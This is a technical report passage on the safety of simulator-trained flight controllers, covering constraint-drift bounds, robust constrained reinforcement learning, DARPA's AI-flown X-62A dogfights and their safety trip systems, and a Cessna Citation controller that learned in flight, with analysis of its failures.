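Success rates alone would not have shown much of this. The quadrotor reached all 12 targets on the circuit, but only 11 legs were free of collisions. The narrowest gap on the circuit was about a metre, compared with at least 1.4 metres in training. Across the 100 Gazebo flights, the average depth was 19 millimetres and the maximum was 97, so at least 20 flights entered a cylinder. If the real quadrotor also did so on 20% of flights, it would still complete ten clean flights in a row about one time in nine.

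### How far a constraint can drift

The usual bound on this kind of drift is the simulation lemma, which applies to the discounted cost J_C. It measures the simulator's error by total variation, the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and in reality. If the chance of being below the minimum altitude at the next step is 2.0% in the simulator and 2.1% in reality, the total variation is at least 0.001.

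Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the total variation is at most e for every state and command. The bound follows in three steps:

1. The discounted future cost from any state lies between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
2. An error of e moves at most that much probability from some next states to others, so it changes the expected future cost by at most e/(1 − γ).
3. The error can recur at every step, with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ).

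Multiplying the last two results gives

|J_C(real) − J_C(simulated)| ≤ γe/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9. A policy that exactly meets a cost budget of 1 in the simulator could therefore have a cost of up to 10.9 on the real aircraft.

This bound is slightly too pessimistic because it counts some probability more than once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the tightest possible version, which gives 9.0 here. The error reaches that value in a simple case where the aircraft stays safe forever in the simulator but in reality has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of dropping below its minimum altitude for good. At 100 steps a second, even this error of 0.001 would put the aircraft below that altitude after ten seconds on average.

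The bounds get worse with longer horizons. With γ = 0.999 and the same error, the usual bound is 999 out of a maximum possible cost of 1,000, and the tight bound is about 500. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that simulators have to be trained differently to improve on this, because better analysis can't remove the bound's dependence on the horizon.

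For flight, the bound is nearly useless at any horizon. An aircraft's present state and command almost completely determine its next state. Suppose the simulator predicts an altitude of 10.000 metres and the real aircraft reaches 10.001. The simulated and real altitude distributions don't overlap, so the total variation is 1, just as it would be if the simulator were wrong by a kilometre. The bound is then 9,900, although the discounted cost can't exceed 100. If turbulence spread both altitudes by about a centimetre, a one-millimetre error would give a total variation of 0.04 and a bound of about 395, still well above that maximum.

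### A bound based on prediction error

A more useful bound measures how far the prediction is from the real next state. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the altitude example it is one millimetre. Applied to a cost and a fixed policy, their result is

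|J_C(real) − J_C(simulated)| ≤ γK_cΔ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γK)].

Here Δ is the largest one-step prediction error, and K_c is the most the cost can change per unit of distance. K is the factor by which a small difference between two states can grow in one step. The formula requires γK < 1. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a related bound for deterministic dynamics, using the ordinary distance between predicted and actual states.

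Suppose the prediction is off by 0.1 millimetres per step, the cost rises by at most 2 per metre, and γ is again 0.99. If the policy corrects small differences by 5% per step, so that K = 0.95, the drift is at most 0.33. If differences neither shrink nor grow, it is at most 2. If they grow by 1% per step, the bound is 198, which is again too large to be useful. A policy that steers the aircraft firmly back on course therefore makes a simulator's errors less dangerous.

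This only works if the cost is smooth. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the minimum altitude has no limit on its slope, so a one-millimetre error can turn a safe step into a violation. Tan and colleagues' cost never changes by more than about 3.2 per metre. Their score, the log-mean-exp of the step costs, can't change by more than the largest change in any single step's cost. If every position in a real flight were within 5 centimetres of the simulated one, the score would differ by at most 0.16.

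In practice the paths differed by much more. Typical positions in Gazebo were 37 centimetres from those in the training simulator, and at that distance the bound allows the score to change by at least 1.2. The average score rose by 0.19, so the bound holds, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether the policy was safe to fly.

### Training for a set of possible aircraft

Designers can also allow for the simulator's errors during training. In a robust constrained Markov decision process, the limit has to hold for every set of dynamics P in a chosen set 𝒫:

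maximise min J_R(π, P) subject to max J_C(π, P) ≤ d,

where the minimum and maximum are over all P in 𝒫. Domain randomisation, by contrast, usually limits the average. Suppose a policy has costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 on five versions of an aircraft. It meets an average budget of 1, but breaks it badly if the real aircraft resembles the fifth.

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, proposed this formulation partly for transfer from simulators, but tested it on an inventory management problem. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) tested a similar idea on six simulated robot tasks. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) adds a bound on how much each policy produced during training can violate the constraint, for any dynamics in the set.

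Adjusting a penalty, as Tan and colleagues did, may not find the best policy for problems like these. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) give a small example with a limit on the highest cost during an episode. A risky action earns 8 points and lets the episode continue, while a safe one earns 4 and ends it. The best policy within the limit takes the risky action 80% of the time and earns about 25.7 points. No fixed penalty leads to that policy, because below a certain penalty the learner does best by always taking the risky action, which breaks the limit, and above it by always taking the safe one, which earns only 4 points. Tan's fixed penalties similarly led to either frequent collisions or rarely reaching the target, possibly for a related reason.

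Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead switch between updates that lower the worst-case cost and updates that raise the reward, depending on which currently needs more improvement. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) also does not assume that some penalty leads to the best permitted policy.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, offer a simpler method that keeps ordinary domain randomisation. At each step, several simulators with slightly different parameters predict the next state. The program measures the variance v of their predictions and replaces the cost c with

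c + wv,

where w is a weight. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree, since these are also where the real robot is more likely to surprise them. Eight simulators were enough in the tests, with little extra training time.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged robot, with ten. SPiDR met the limit on both. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. This is good evidence that SPiDR can work on hardware, but neither robot flies, and the limits were on average cost.

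The guarantee depends on the weight w being large enough, and choosing w requires some knowledge of how inaccurate the simulators are. To set it, As and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it on the real robot until the measured cost approaches the budget, though the first deployment is safe only if the starting value is high enough.

The variance also can't reveal an error that all the simulators share, such as a missing aerodynamic force. The formal proof rules this out by assuming that the real dynamics are close to the simulators' average, as measured by KL divergence. This measure has the same weakness as total variation and becomes infinite when deterministic predictions differ at all. SPiDR did better in practice than this suggests. In a simulated test where the race car's training model left out tyre forces, SPiDR was the only method compared that still met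 the limit.

### Tightening the limit

The simplest precaution is to train with a stricter budget than the real one. If the drift is at most 0.33, a policy that meets a budget of 0.67 in training will meet a budget of 1 on the real aircraft. The total-variation bound of 9.9 would require a training budget of −8.9, which no policy can meet.

As and colleagues tried this on the real race car. A tighter budget reduced violations, but even a training budget of zero did not bring them within the limit. One problem was that the algorithm failed to find a policy with zero cost. A uniform margin also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate, whereas SPiDR adds caution mainly where the simulators disagree.

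Obstacle constraints can be tightened simply by making the obstacles larger in the simulator, much as the Delft racing team trained with narrow gates. Tan and colleagues suggest a margin to cover the 97-millimetre error in Gazebo, but did not test it. Adding 10 centimetres to each cylinder's radius would narrow the one-metre gap on their circuit to about 80 centimetres, before allowing for the size of the quadrotor. The margin would also be based on the largest error in 100 flights, so by the rule of three, up to 3% of later flights might exceed it.

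### What caution costs, and aircraft outside the set

Each of these precautions can make a policy slower or less capable. When Ferede and colleagues increased the variation in training from none to 30% for their larger racing drone, the average reward in simulation fell from 99 to 74, while the crash rate fell from 2.0% to 0.1%. In real flights of the smaller drone, average speed was about 7.1 m/s with 10% variation and 6.4 m/s with 30%.

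Caution may reduce performance less on real hardware than in the simulator. The race car tested by As and colleagues did better with SPiDR than with ordinary domain randomisation, because the less cautious policies drove too fast and overshot the target. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained a robust policy for a simulated running robot. It received less reward than other policies during training, but the most when the researchers changed gravity in the tests.

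A robust guarantee covers only aircraft in the chosen set, though a policy sometimes works outside it. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested a policy under variations in gravity four times as large as in training, and it kept within its limit. Ferede's policies, each specialised for one drone, nearly always crashed the other in simulation. Even with 30% variation, the thrust setting for the smaller drone reached only 18.6, below the larger drone's 27.1.

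Robust training adds no in-flight check like the one on Fisac's quadrotor, so an operator can't rely on the policy for a warning in such a case.

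## Fighter agents trained in simulation and flown on the X-62A

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) put simulator-trained policies, which the programme calls agents, in control of the X-62A. This aircraft, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 fighter jet that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Two pilots sat on board, and a separate system could take control away from the agent. The agents went on to fly mock dogfights (close-range air combat) against an F-16 with a human pilot. Officials report that no agent broke the "training rules", but this claim covers less than it appears to.

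### From simulated dogfights to a crewed opponent

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. In August 2020, agents from several developers fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The agents learned by trial and error over "billions" of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

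Programme manager Ryan Hefron told reporters that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. An agent could therefore have won with a turn that would break a real F-16, and nobody would have counted it as a violation. The developers added the rule before the live flights.

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first, but the newly upgraded X-62A let the developers skip that phase and save a year or more (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). They still worked up to live flight in stages. Search (2025) lists these in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* as software simulation, then simulation with real hardware, then flight.

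Two features of the set-up made it easier to move from simulation to real flight. First, the agent operated the stick, rudder and throttle, and a conventional flight control system determined how to move the control surfaces in response. That system also makes constant corrections, because an F-16 doesn't return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance. Swift, the racing drone, similarly had a conventional controller between its policy and its motors. Second, the agent didn't have to find its opponent with sensors, because the opponent supplied its own position and motion. This largely avoided the kind of faulty position estimates that caused several of the Delft racing drone's crashes.

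Agents first controlled the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flight tests, which ACE shared with the laboratory's own programme on longer-range combat. Agents flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). All the opponents were simulated, so the agents could not collide with them.

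In September 2023 the agents flew against a real F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, by Kohler (2024) for the Air Force, reports that the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. They were flying nose to nose, so this is probably their combined closing speed, at which they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first close-range combat tests in the air between an AI-flown F-16 and a human-flown one. Hefron declined to tell reporters who won because the results are classified.

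### What kept the aircraft safe

A safety trip system lets experimental software fly until the aircraft reaches a set limit, then takes control from the software. This protection doesn't depend on how well the agent flies. An official from the Air Force Research Laboratory's programme said the X-62A's trip system was key to the pace of testing, because it let the team fly a new agent within hours without running into safety or airworthiness problems.

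The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves. Kohler said they never did so in the dogfights, and Hefron said that pilots had not needed to take over in the earlier flights either. But the officials did not publish how often the automatic system tripped, and it could have tripped several times in a flight where no pilot intervened.

The team also introduced the more dangerous manoeuvres gradually. The agents flew first defensively, then offensively, and finally nose to nose. Aircraft closing nose to nose from 2,000 feet apart are about a second from colliding, which leaves a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake, so the team needed evidence from easier engagements first. James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, said this kind of flying is dangerous for human pilots too, pointing to dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16 and F/A-18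 pilots over the last few decades.

No formal proof showed that the agents themselves would meet safety requirements. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Defense Department as saying that the team had developed ways to train and test agents for compliance with safety requirements "in advance of formal verification methods". The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the developers, built safety protocols and training rules into the test software and monitored them before the flight.

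A trip can be too blunt when the useful flying is close to a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler safety filter on the X-62A in September 2024. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup controller:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the safety margin that would remain if the aircraft switched to the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and β sets how early the filter intervenes. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. When h reaches 0, λ is 1 and the backup controller has taken over.

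A human pilot flew these tests, sometimes trying to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. In one, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the filter enforced them by keeping the command within that range. In the team's model, the load on the aircraft follows the command with a lag and never overshoots it, so this should have been enough. The measured load still went past the limits by fractions of a g, which did no harm but would violate a hard constraint.

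### Two meanings of "training rules"

The Debrief quoted Valpiani as saying in April 2024 that "there were no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign. In the Air Force, training rules are the rules for pilots who practise combat, and Valpiani described them as codifying airmen's safety and ethical norms. The quote does not mean that the agents never broke a limit while they were learning.

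The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) has a chapter of rules for air-to-air practice. Aircraft must stay inside designated airspace. They may manoeuvre without restriction only above 5,000 feet over the ground, with five nautical miles of visibility and a set distance from clouds. The lowest aircraft determines which restrictions apply to everyone. An engagement ends when anyone calls "knock-it-off". The Air Force issued a later edition, *AFMAN11-214* (2022), two days before the first AI flights.

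Some of these rules, such as a minimum altitude, are constraints in the ordinary sense. Others cover crew preparations, such as checking the trigger before simulating gunfire, which an agent that controls only stick, rudder and throttle has no way to follow or break.

Valpiani's statement is therefore about how the trained agents behaved in the air, not about violations in the simulator where they learned. There were probably a great many of those over billions of runs. The statement also covers the agents together with their protections. Valpiani credited the X-62A's safety features with letting the team take "elevated technical risk". We can't tell from the record how the same agents would have flown without the trip system.

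FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* concludes from the absence of violations that the AI flew just as safely as a human pilot. Supporting that conclusion would require comparing the AI's violation rate with human pilots' rates over many more flights.

### How much 21 flights can show

Official and press accounts agree that there were 21 test flights, but not on whether that number includes the dogfights. According to DefenseScoop, the Defense Department reported 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler gives 21 for the whole effort, in an account that ends with the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfight phase, both in its report on the press briefing and in *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*.

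The official version is more likely to be right, because it comes from the organisations that flew the aircraft and its dates run into the month of the first dogfights. The magazine's briefing report also gives a different speed from theirs, Mach 2, which is at least 1,300 miles per hour. The 21 flights therefore probably include the dogfights, in which case fewer than 21 involved a real opponent.

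Suppose that all 21 flights were free of violations. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/21, or 14%, on the violation rate per flight. The approximation is slightly too high for so few flights, and the exact calculation is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13%.

A controller that broke a rule in one flight out of eight could quite plausibly have produced this record. Each flight included several engagements, but they weren't independent, so counting them separately would make the limit look too low.

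Even the 13% figure is valid only if every flight tested the same controller. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Not all of these changes were to the agents, but the agents also varied. Three companies and the Johns Hopkins laboratory supplied them, and the team swapped agents both during and between flights, as Aerospace America reports.

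If each of the four suppliers had flown about five of the flights, the limit for any one supplier's agents would be about 45%. For a version that made only one flight, it would be 95%, which is almost uninformative. Many of the changes presumably made the agents safer, but clean flights can't show by how much. The flights also became harder during the programme, so a clean flight against a simulated opponent in December 2022 is weak evidence that a nose-to-nose pass in September 2023 would be clean too.

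### Learning on the ground between flights

The agents kept improving during the test campaigns. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers could use data from a flight to update an agent, test it and fly it again within hours. During the September 2023 flights, they often changed the software overnight and sometimes uploaded the new version while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air.

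Engineers made the changes on the ground before uploading them in the air, so the uploads were not online learning. The published accounts don't describe any agent that updated its own parameters using data from its current flight. Each version was in effect a frozen policy until the engineers replaced it. Swift's developers worked the same way, whereas Pan's quadrotor received new policies while it was flying.

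Updating an agent on the ground lets engineers catch a bad update before it flies. They can test the new version in thousands of simulated engagements and go back to the old one if it does worse. With online learning, a bad update affects the aircraft immediately. Ground updates are still risky because each new version first takes off with no flight record. On the X-62A, the trip system and the safety pilots guarded against that risk.

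The updates were needed partly because the simulator was not entirely accurate. After the first flights, Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were expected. DARPA did not publish details of these differences. A slightly slower turn or a tendency to drift towards the edge of the airspace would fit his description, but only the drift would matter much for safety.

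### Later agents on fighter aircraft

The Have Remy project tested the transfer from simulation more directly. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin to train agents to evade missiles, using domain randomisation in simplified simulations. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five then flew the X-62A against simulated missiles in about half a dozen flights that autumn, Aerospace America reports. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points and describes the transfer as robust. The project also tested software that monitors how closely an agent's real flying matches its simulated flying, which would have been useful to most of the drone teams.

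In each test, the crew took back control once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded safety parameters. The team had therefore planned for agents to exceed their limits, but neither account gives the number of times this happened. One agent surprised its crew by banking right and pushing the nose down to turn left, which lifted them out of their seats under negative g. The agent may have learned this manoeuvre in simulation, so it was not necessarily a violation, or even an error in the transfer from simulation to flight. Pilots rarely turn this way, so a designer might not think to set a limit against it.

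In Europe, the defence company Helsing trained an agent called Centaur by self-play, in which an agent improves by fighting versions of itself. Helsing (2025) says Centaur can gain decades of simulated combat experience in 24 hours. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, it flew a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea in combat beyond visual range. It used the aircraft's sensors and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Collisions are much less likely at such distances than in a dogfight.

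Airframer reports that a second Gripen acted as the opponent in all three flights, but Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* says only the third flight had a real opponent. Saab's own statement, in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E*, also identifies the third flight as the one against a real Gripen D. Saab stresses that the tests needed neither an experimental aircraft nor a military range. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

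The X-62A began to use real sensor data in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent used an infrared sensor to intercept a live T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. This removed one of the simplifications of the ACE dogfights, in which the opponent had supplied its own position. The same month, the Test Pilot School tested improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users set, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Neither Helsing nor Lockheed Martin published violation counts for these flights, so even the rule of three can't be applied to them.

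Until 2026, all of the US flights used one aircraft, the X-62A. The Air Force and DARPA have since fitted a group of ordinary F-16s with equipment that lets an agent fly them, under a programme called VENOM. Check flights began in June 2026, and an agent took control about a month later (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). The equipment leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents in combat beyond visual range, with multiple aircraft flying at once.

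## A passenger-class jet whose controller learned in flight

The X-62A's engineers updated their agents on the ground. In November 2022, a few weeks before those agents first flew, a team from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology let a controller learn in flight on a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engine business jet with pilots on board. The controller began every trial with no model of the aircraft and no earlier training, and had about a minute to learn from the aircraft's responses.

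The jet is certified under CS-25, the European rules for large aeroplanes, which also apply to airliners. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) describe the flights as, to their knowledge, the world's first demonstration of online reinforcement learning for automatic flight control in this category. In their later journal article, *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (2024), they claim more broadly that earlier work had tested reinforcement learning for flight control only on models, not on real aircraft. This overlooks small drones such as Fisac's quadrotor, which had learned in the air years before. The X-15 research aircraft carried a controller that adjusted itself in flight even earlier, in the 1960s.

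The team wanted a controller that could cope with failures. A conventional controller relies on a model of the intact aircraft, and that model may be badly wrong after a control surface jams or ice builds up on a wing. A controller that can learn to fly an unknown aircraft from scratch should, in theory, also learn to fly a damaged one.

### How the controller learned

The method is called incremental approximate dynamic programming. It uses no neural network and consists of three calculations.

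The first builds a local model of the aircraft. Let x be the aircraft's state, which for pitch means the pitch rate and the angle of attack, and let u be the position of the control surface. The model predicts changes from one time step to the next:

Δxₜ₊₁ ≈ F Δxₜ + G Δuₜ.

F describes how the present motion continues by itself, and G describes the effect of moving the surface. An aircraft's full dynamics are nonlinear, but a linear model is accurate enough over a thousandth of a second. Constant sensor errors cancel out because the model uses only changes.

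The program estimates F and G by recursive least squares. At each step it compares the predicted change with the measured one and adjusts F and G to reduce the error. It also multiplies the weight of older data by about 0.996 per step in the team's published settings. At 1,000 updates a second, this means the estimates depend mostly on data from roughly the last quarter of a second.

The second calculation estimates future cost. The cost of one step is

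c = Q (actual rate − commanded rate)² + R u²,

where Q and R set the importance of accuracy and of small control movements. The program assumes that the total future cost is a quadratic function of the state,

V(x) = xᵀPx,

where x now also includes the commanded rate. It then looks for the matrix P that best satisfies

V(xₜ) = cₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁).

The published discount factor is γ = 0.4, so a cost five steps ahead has only about 1% of its full weight. Anything beyond the next few steps therefore has almost no effect on the controller's actions.

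The third calculation chooses the change in control that minimises this estimated cost:

Δu = −(R + γGᵀPG)⁻¹ [R u + γGᵀP(x + FΔx)].

The term x + FΔx is the state the model predicts if the surface stays where it is. The formula calculates a surface movement to reduce the cost of that state, using G to determine the direction.

The cost function doesn't include altitude, airspeed or bank angle, so the controller had no safety constraint to satisfy. It could follow a commanded roll rate closely and still end up banked. For instance, a steady error of 0.1 degrees per second adds up to 6 degrees of bank in a minute. Konatala and colleagues found that the aircraft was left with some unwanted pitch or bank at the end of manoeuvres.

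"No earlier training" is true only of F, G and P, which the program erased after every trial so that the controller started without a model. The team had already chosen Q, R, γ and the forgetting rate to suit the aircraft, using an optimisation tool and a detailed simulation of this same Citation.

### Learning in stages and learning continuously

The program can only learn G if the control surfaces move, so for the first 20 to 25 seconds of each trial it moved them in a preset pattern, regardless of how the aircraft responded. Later it added a small sine wave to the controller's commands. These movements were the exploration, and the researchers chose their size in advance.

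In the first successful trial of staged learning, the program spent 20 seconds estimating F and G and then froze them. For the next 40 seconds it controlled the pitch rate while collecting data, and it updated P during the last five seconds. It then froze P too and followed commanded pitch rates for another 40 seconds. Training and deployment thus took 100 seconds in a single flight.

With continuous learning, the program kept updating F, G and P after the opening movements, while it was following commands. The policy was never frozen, so there was no separate deployment phase.

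### Results of 36 trials

In the first two campaigns (November 2022 and August 2023), 16 of the 21 trials met the design specification. All five failures were among the ten trials in which the controller learned in stages; it learned continuously in the other 11. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adds 15 trials from December 2023, including the first failures since the change to continuous learning.

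| Campaign | Learning | Axis | Trials | Met the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | In stages | Pitch | 6 | 4 |
| November 2022 | In stages | Roll | 2 | 0 |
| August 2023 | In stages | Pitch | 1 | 1 |
| August 2023 | In stages | Roll | 1 | 0 |
| August 2023 | Continuous | Pitch | 3 | 3 |
| August 2023 | Continuous | Roll | 8 | 8 |
| December 2023 | Initial checks, or continuous with flaps and gear fixed | Roll | 9 | 9 |
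| December 2023 | Continuous, with flaps or gear moving | Roll | 6 | 4 |

A trial met the specification if the controller's response matched the design goals, such as following the commanded rate. The team published no numerical threshold. It counted the first trial as meeting the specification even though the response oscillated, yet it calls the third trial the first success. A later roll trial that oscillated and had large prediction errors failed.

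The gap between the two ways of learning in the first 21 trials is probably not due to chance. If five failures were spread randomly among 21 trials, all five would be in a given group of ten only about 1.2% of the time. But the comparison was not controlled, because the staged trials came first. The team used them to find suitable test movements, durations and commands, and the continuous trials benefited from what it learned. The team flew both methods on the same day only once, in August 2023, when one of two staged trials failed and all four continuous trials succeeded.

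The program erased everything after each trial, so no learned policy was used in a second trial. The results show how reliably the method learned, but not how safe any one policy would have been on later flights.

### A control effect with the wrong sign

Two pitch trials failed in November 2022 because the program had estimated the elevator's effect with the wrong sign. It had then frozen the estimate, so it could not correct the mistake.

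A simplified version of the controller shows why this matters so much. Suppose there is one state variable, an error e that should be zero, and no penalty on control. Moving the surface by Δu changes the error by gΔu, but the program works with an estimate ĝ. If the error would otherwise stay constant, the control formula reduces to

Δu = −e/ĝ,

and the next error is

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + gΔu = eₜ(1 − g/ĝ).

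If the estimate is perfect (ĝ = g), the error disappears in one step. If it has the right size but the wrong sign (ĝ = −g), the error doubles at every step.

Suppose that one degree of elevator lowers the pitch rate by 0.5 degrees per second, and that the nose is rising 0.4 degrees per second too fast. The right correction is 0.8 degrees of elevator. A program that has the sign of the elevator's effect wrong moves it 0.8 degrees the other way, which doubles the error to 0.8 degrees per second. If it keeps correcting this way, the error reaches 6.4 degrees per second after four corrections.

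Misestimating the size of the elevator's effect is much less serious than getting its sign wrong. If the program's estimate is twice the true value, each correction is too small and the error halves at every step. If the estimate is half the true value, the error swings back and forth without shrinking, and the swings grow only if the estimate is even lower. But when the sign is wrong, the error grows whatever the size of the estimate.

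The real controller also penalised large control movements, which slows this growth. Flight data from the two failed trials show that it still started in the wrong direction. The bad model also corrupted the estimate of future cost. P must be positive definite so that every error has a positive cost, but in these trials it no longer was. A controller that minimises such an estimate may treat a larger error as an improvement.

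Konatala and colleagues suspect sensor noise and delays, which they had not yet fully investigated. In one millisecond, the pitch rate changes so little that noise can easily hide the change. The elevator's position reached the computer in less than a millisecond, but the pitch rate took about 15 milliseconds and the angle of attack about 100. The program could therefore match a response to an elevator movement that happened after the response.

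The short memory may have made this worse. The estimates were unstable after the opening movements, and a program with a quarter-second memory soon loses most of the data from them. If the November flights used settings close to the published ones, the frozen values depended heavily on the last moments before the freeze. This would fit the team's finding that the timing of the freeze was critical.

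One remedy they propose is to penalise estimates with the wrong sign. This takes very little prior knowledge, since any pilot knows which way the elevator moves the nose. But the penalty might leave the controller unable to tolerate a sensor whose signal has the wrong sign, an ability the team counts as an advantage. Another option is to update the model less often, so that each change is large enough to stand out from the noise.

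### Why roll was harder

All three staged roll trials failed. An aircraft like the Citation tends to return to its original pitch attitude after a small disturbance, but a small uncorrected bank slowly increases. The first 20 seconds, when the controller was not yet reacting, were therefore riskier for roll than for pitch.

In November the team used the same kind of opening movement for both axes, a 3-2-1-1, which deflects the control surface in alternating directions for three, two, one and one units of time. The aileron's deflection mostly sets how fast the aircraft rolls, so the bank angle keeps changing while the aileron is deflected. Counting one direction as positive, the total is 3 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 1, which leaves the aircraft banked. In one of the November trials, the aircraft had left level flight before the controller's parameters could settle.

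For August the team shortened the learning phases and replaced the pattern with doublets, which are equal deflections in each direction. The aircraft now stayed level during the opening movements, but the program froze the controller before it had finished learning, and the aircraft then turned away from level flight. A longer phase would have given the controller more time to learn, but it would also have given the bank more time to grow.

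Continuous learning avoided this problem because the controller could act on what it had learned so far and improve while flying. According to Konatala and colleagues, the August data still contained errors in G, the estimated control effect, but the controller compensated for them and kept control. In the simplified example, a wrong sign that lasts for three steps multiplies the error by eight, and the first correct estimate then removes the error, which cannot happen if the wrong sign is frozen.

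### Moving the flaps while the controller was learning

The team tested adaptation by changing the aircraft's shape. In August 2023 the pilots lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps, trimmed the aircraft, and then switched the controller on. It learned to follow roll commands in each configuration, although its response oscillated slightly with the flaps at 40 degrees. The learned matrix P differed most between normal flight and 40 degrees of flap, which suggests that the controller had adapted to the change in shape.

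A real failure would happen while the controller was already flying the aircraft. The December trials came closer to this situation, because the pilots moved the landing gear or flaps while the controller was learning. The controller coped with the gear in one trial and with 15 degrees of flap in three. In one of those three, the pilots extended the flaps after about 60 seconds and retracted them at 100 seconds, with no visible effect on how well the aircraft followed its commands.

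Both trials that went on to 40 degrees of flap failed. The verification paper lists them in its results table without explaining them, and still counts adaptation to different configurations as verified. The controller had flown successfully at 40 degrees when it started there, so the transition may have caused the failures. Two trials are not enough to tell, but they were the hardest test of the ability the team had set out to develop.

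None of the other 24 continuous trials failed. Even if all 24 had been full, independent tests of the same controller, the failure rate could still be as high as about 12%.

### What kept the aircraft safe

The controller had no safety constraint of its own, so protection came from the aircraft, the pilots and the design of the tests.

The controller handled only one axis at a time. The ailerons and rudder stayed in their trimmed positions during pitch trials, and the elevator did during roll trials. The pilots trimmed the aircraft before each trial at speeds of 91 to 106 metres per second and altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 metres, which left plenty of height for a recovery. A computer generated the commands, which the team chose to keep changes in speed small and the aircraft inside airspace agreed with the pilots beforehand. The available airspace and the aircraft's operating limits also set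 the maximum length of a trial.

The controller sent its commands through an experimental fly-by-wire system, which turns electronic commands into movements of the control surfaces. Delft had this system certified for the Citation. It uses the aircraft's ordinary autopilot servos, which have limited power, so the controller could not move the surfaces as forcefully as a pilot could. Weiser, Milz and colleagues tested several other controllers on the same jet and often found this limit an advantage, because it forced them to make their designs more mature (*Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft*, 2024).

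Delft's test pilots and staff were responsible for safety, and a safety pilot could intervene. Before each flight, the final software had to pass a full set of tests on the real aircraft. The engineers checked that switching on a controller did not jerk the control surfaces. They also moved the sensors by hand to see whether the surfaces responded in the right direction.

These ground tests could catch a reversed wire but not the error that spoiled the November trials. A parked aircraft doesn't pitch when its elevator moves, so the program can't learn the elevator's effect on the ground. The team had also planned to have the flight software control a real-time simulation of the aircraft, but had to skip this step because the aircraft model was not available in a form the software could use.

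The team also introduced the controller in stages. They first ran only the model estimation in flight and checked the data afterwards, then added the cost estimate, and finally let the controller follow commands.

### Searching for the worst aircraft

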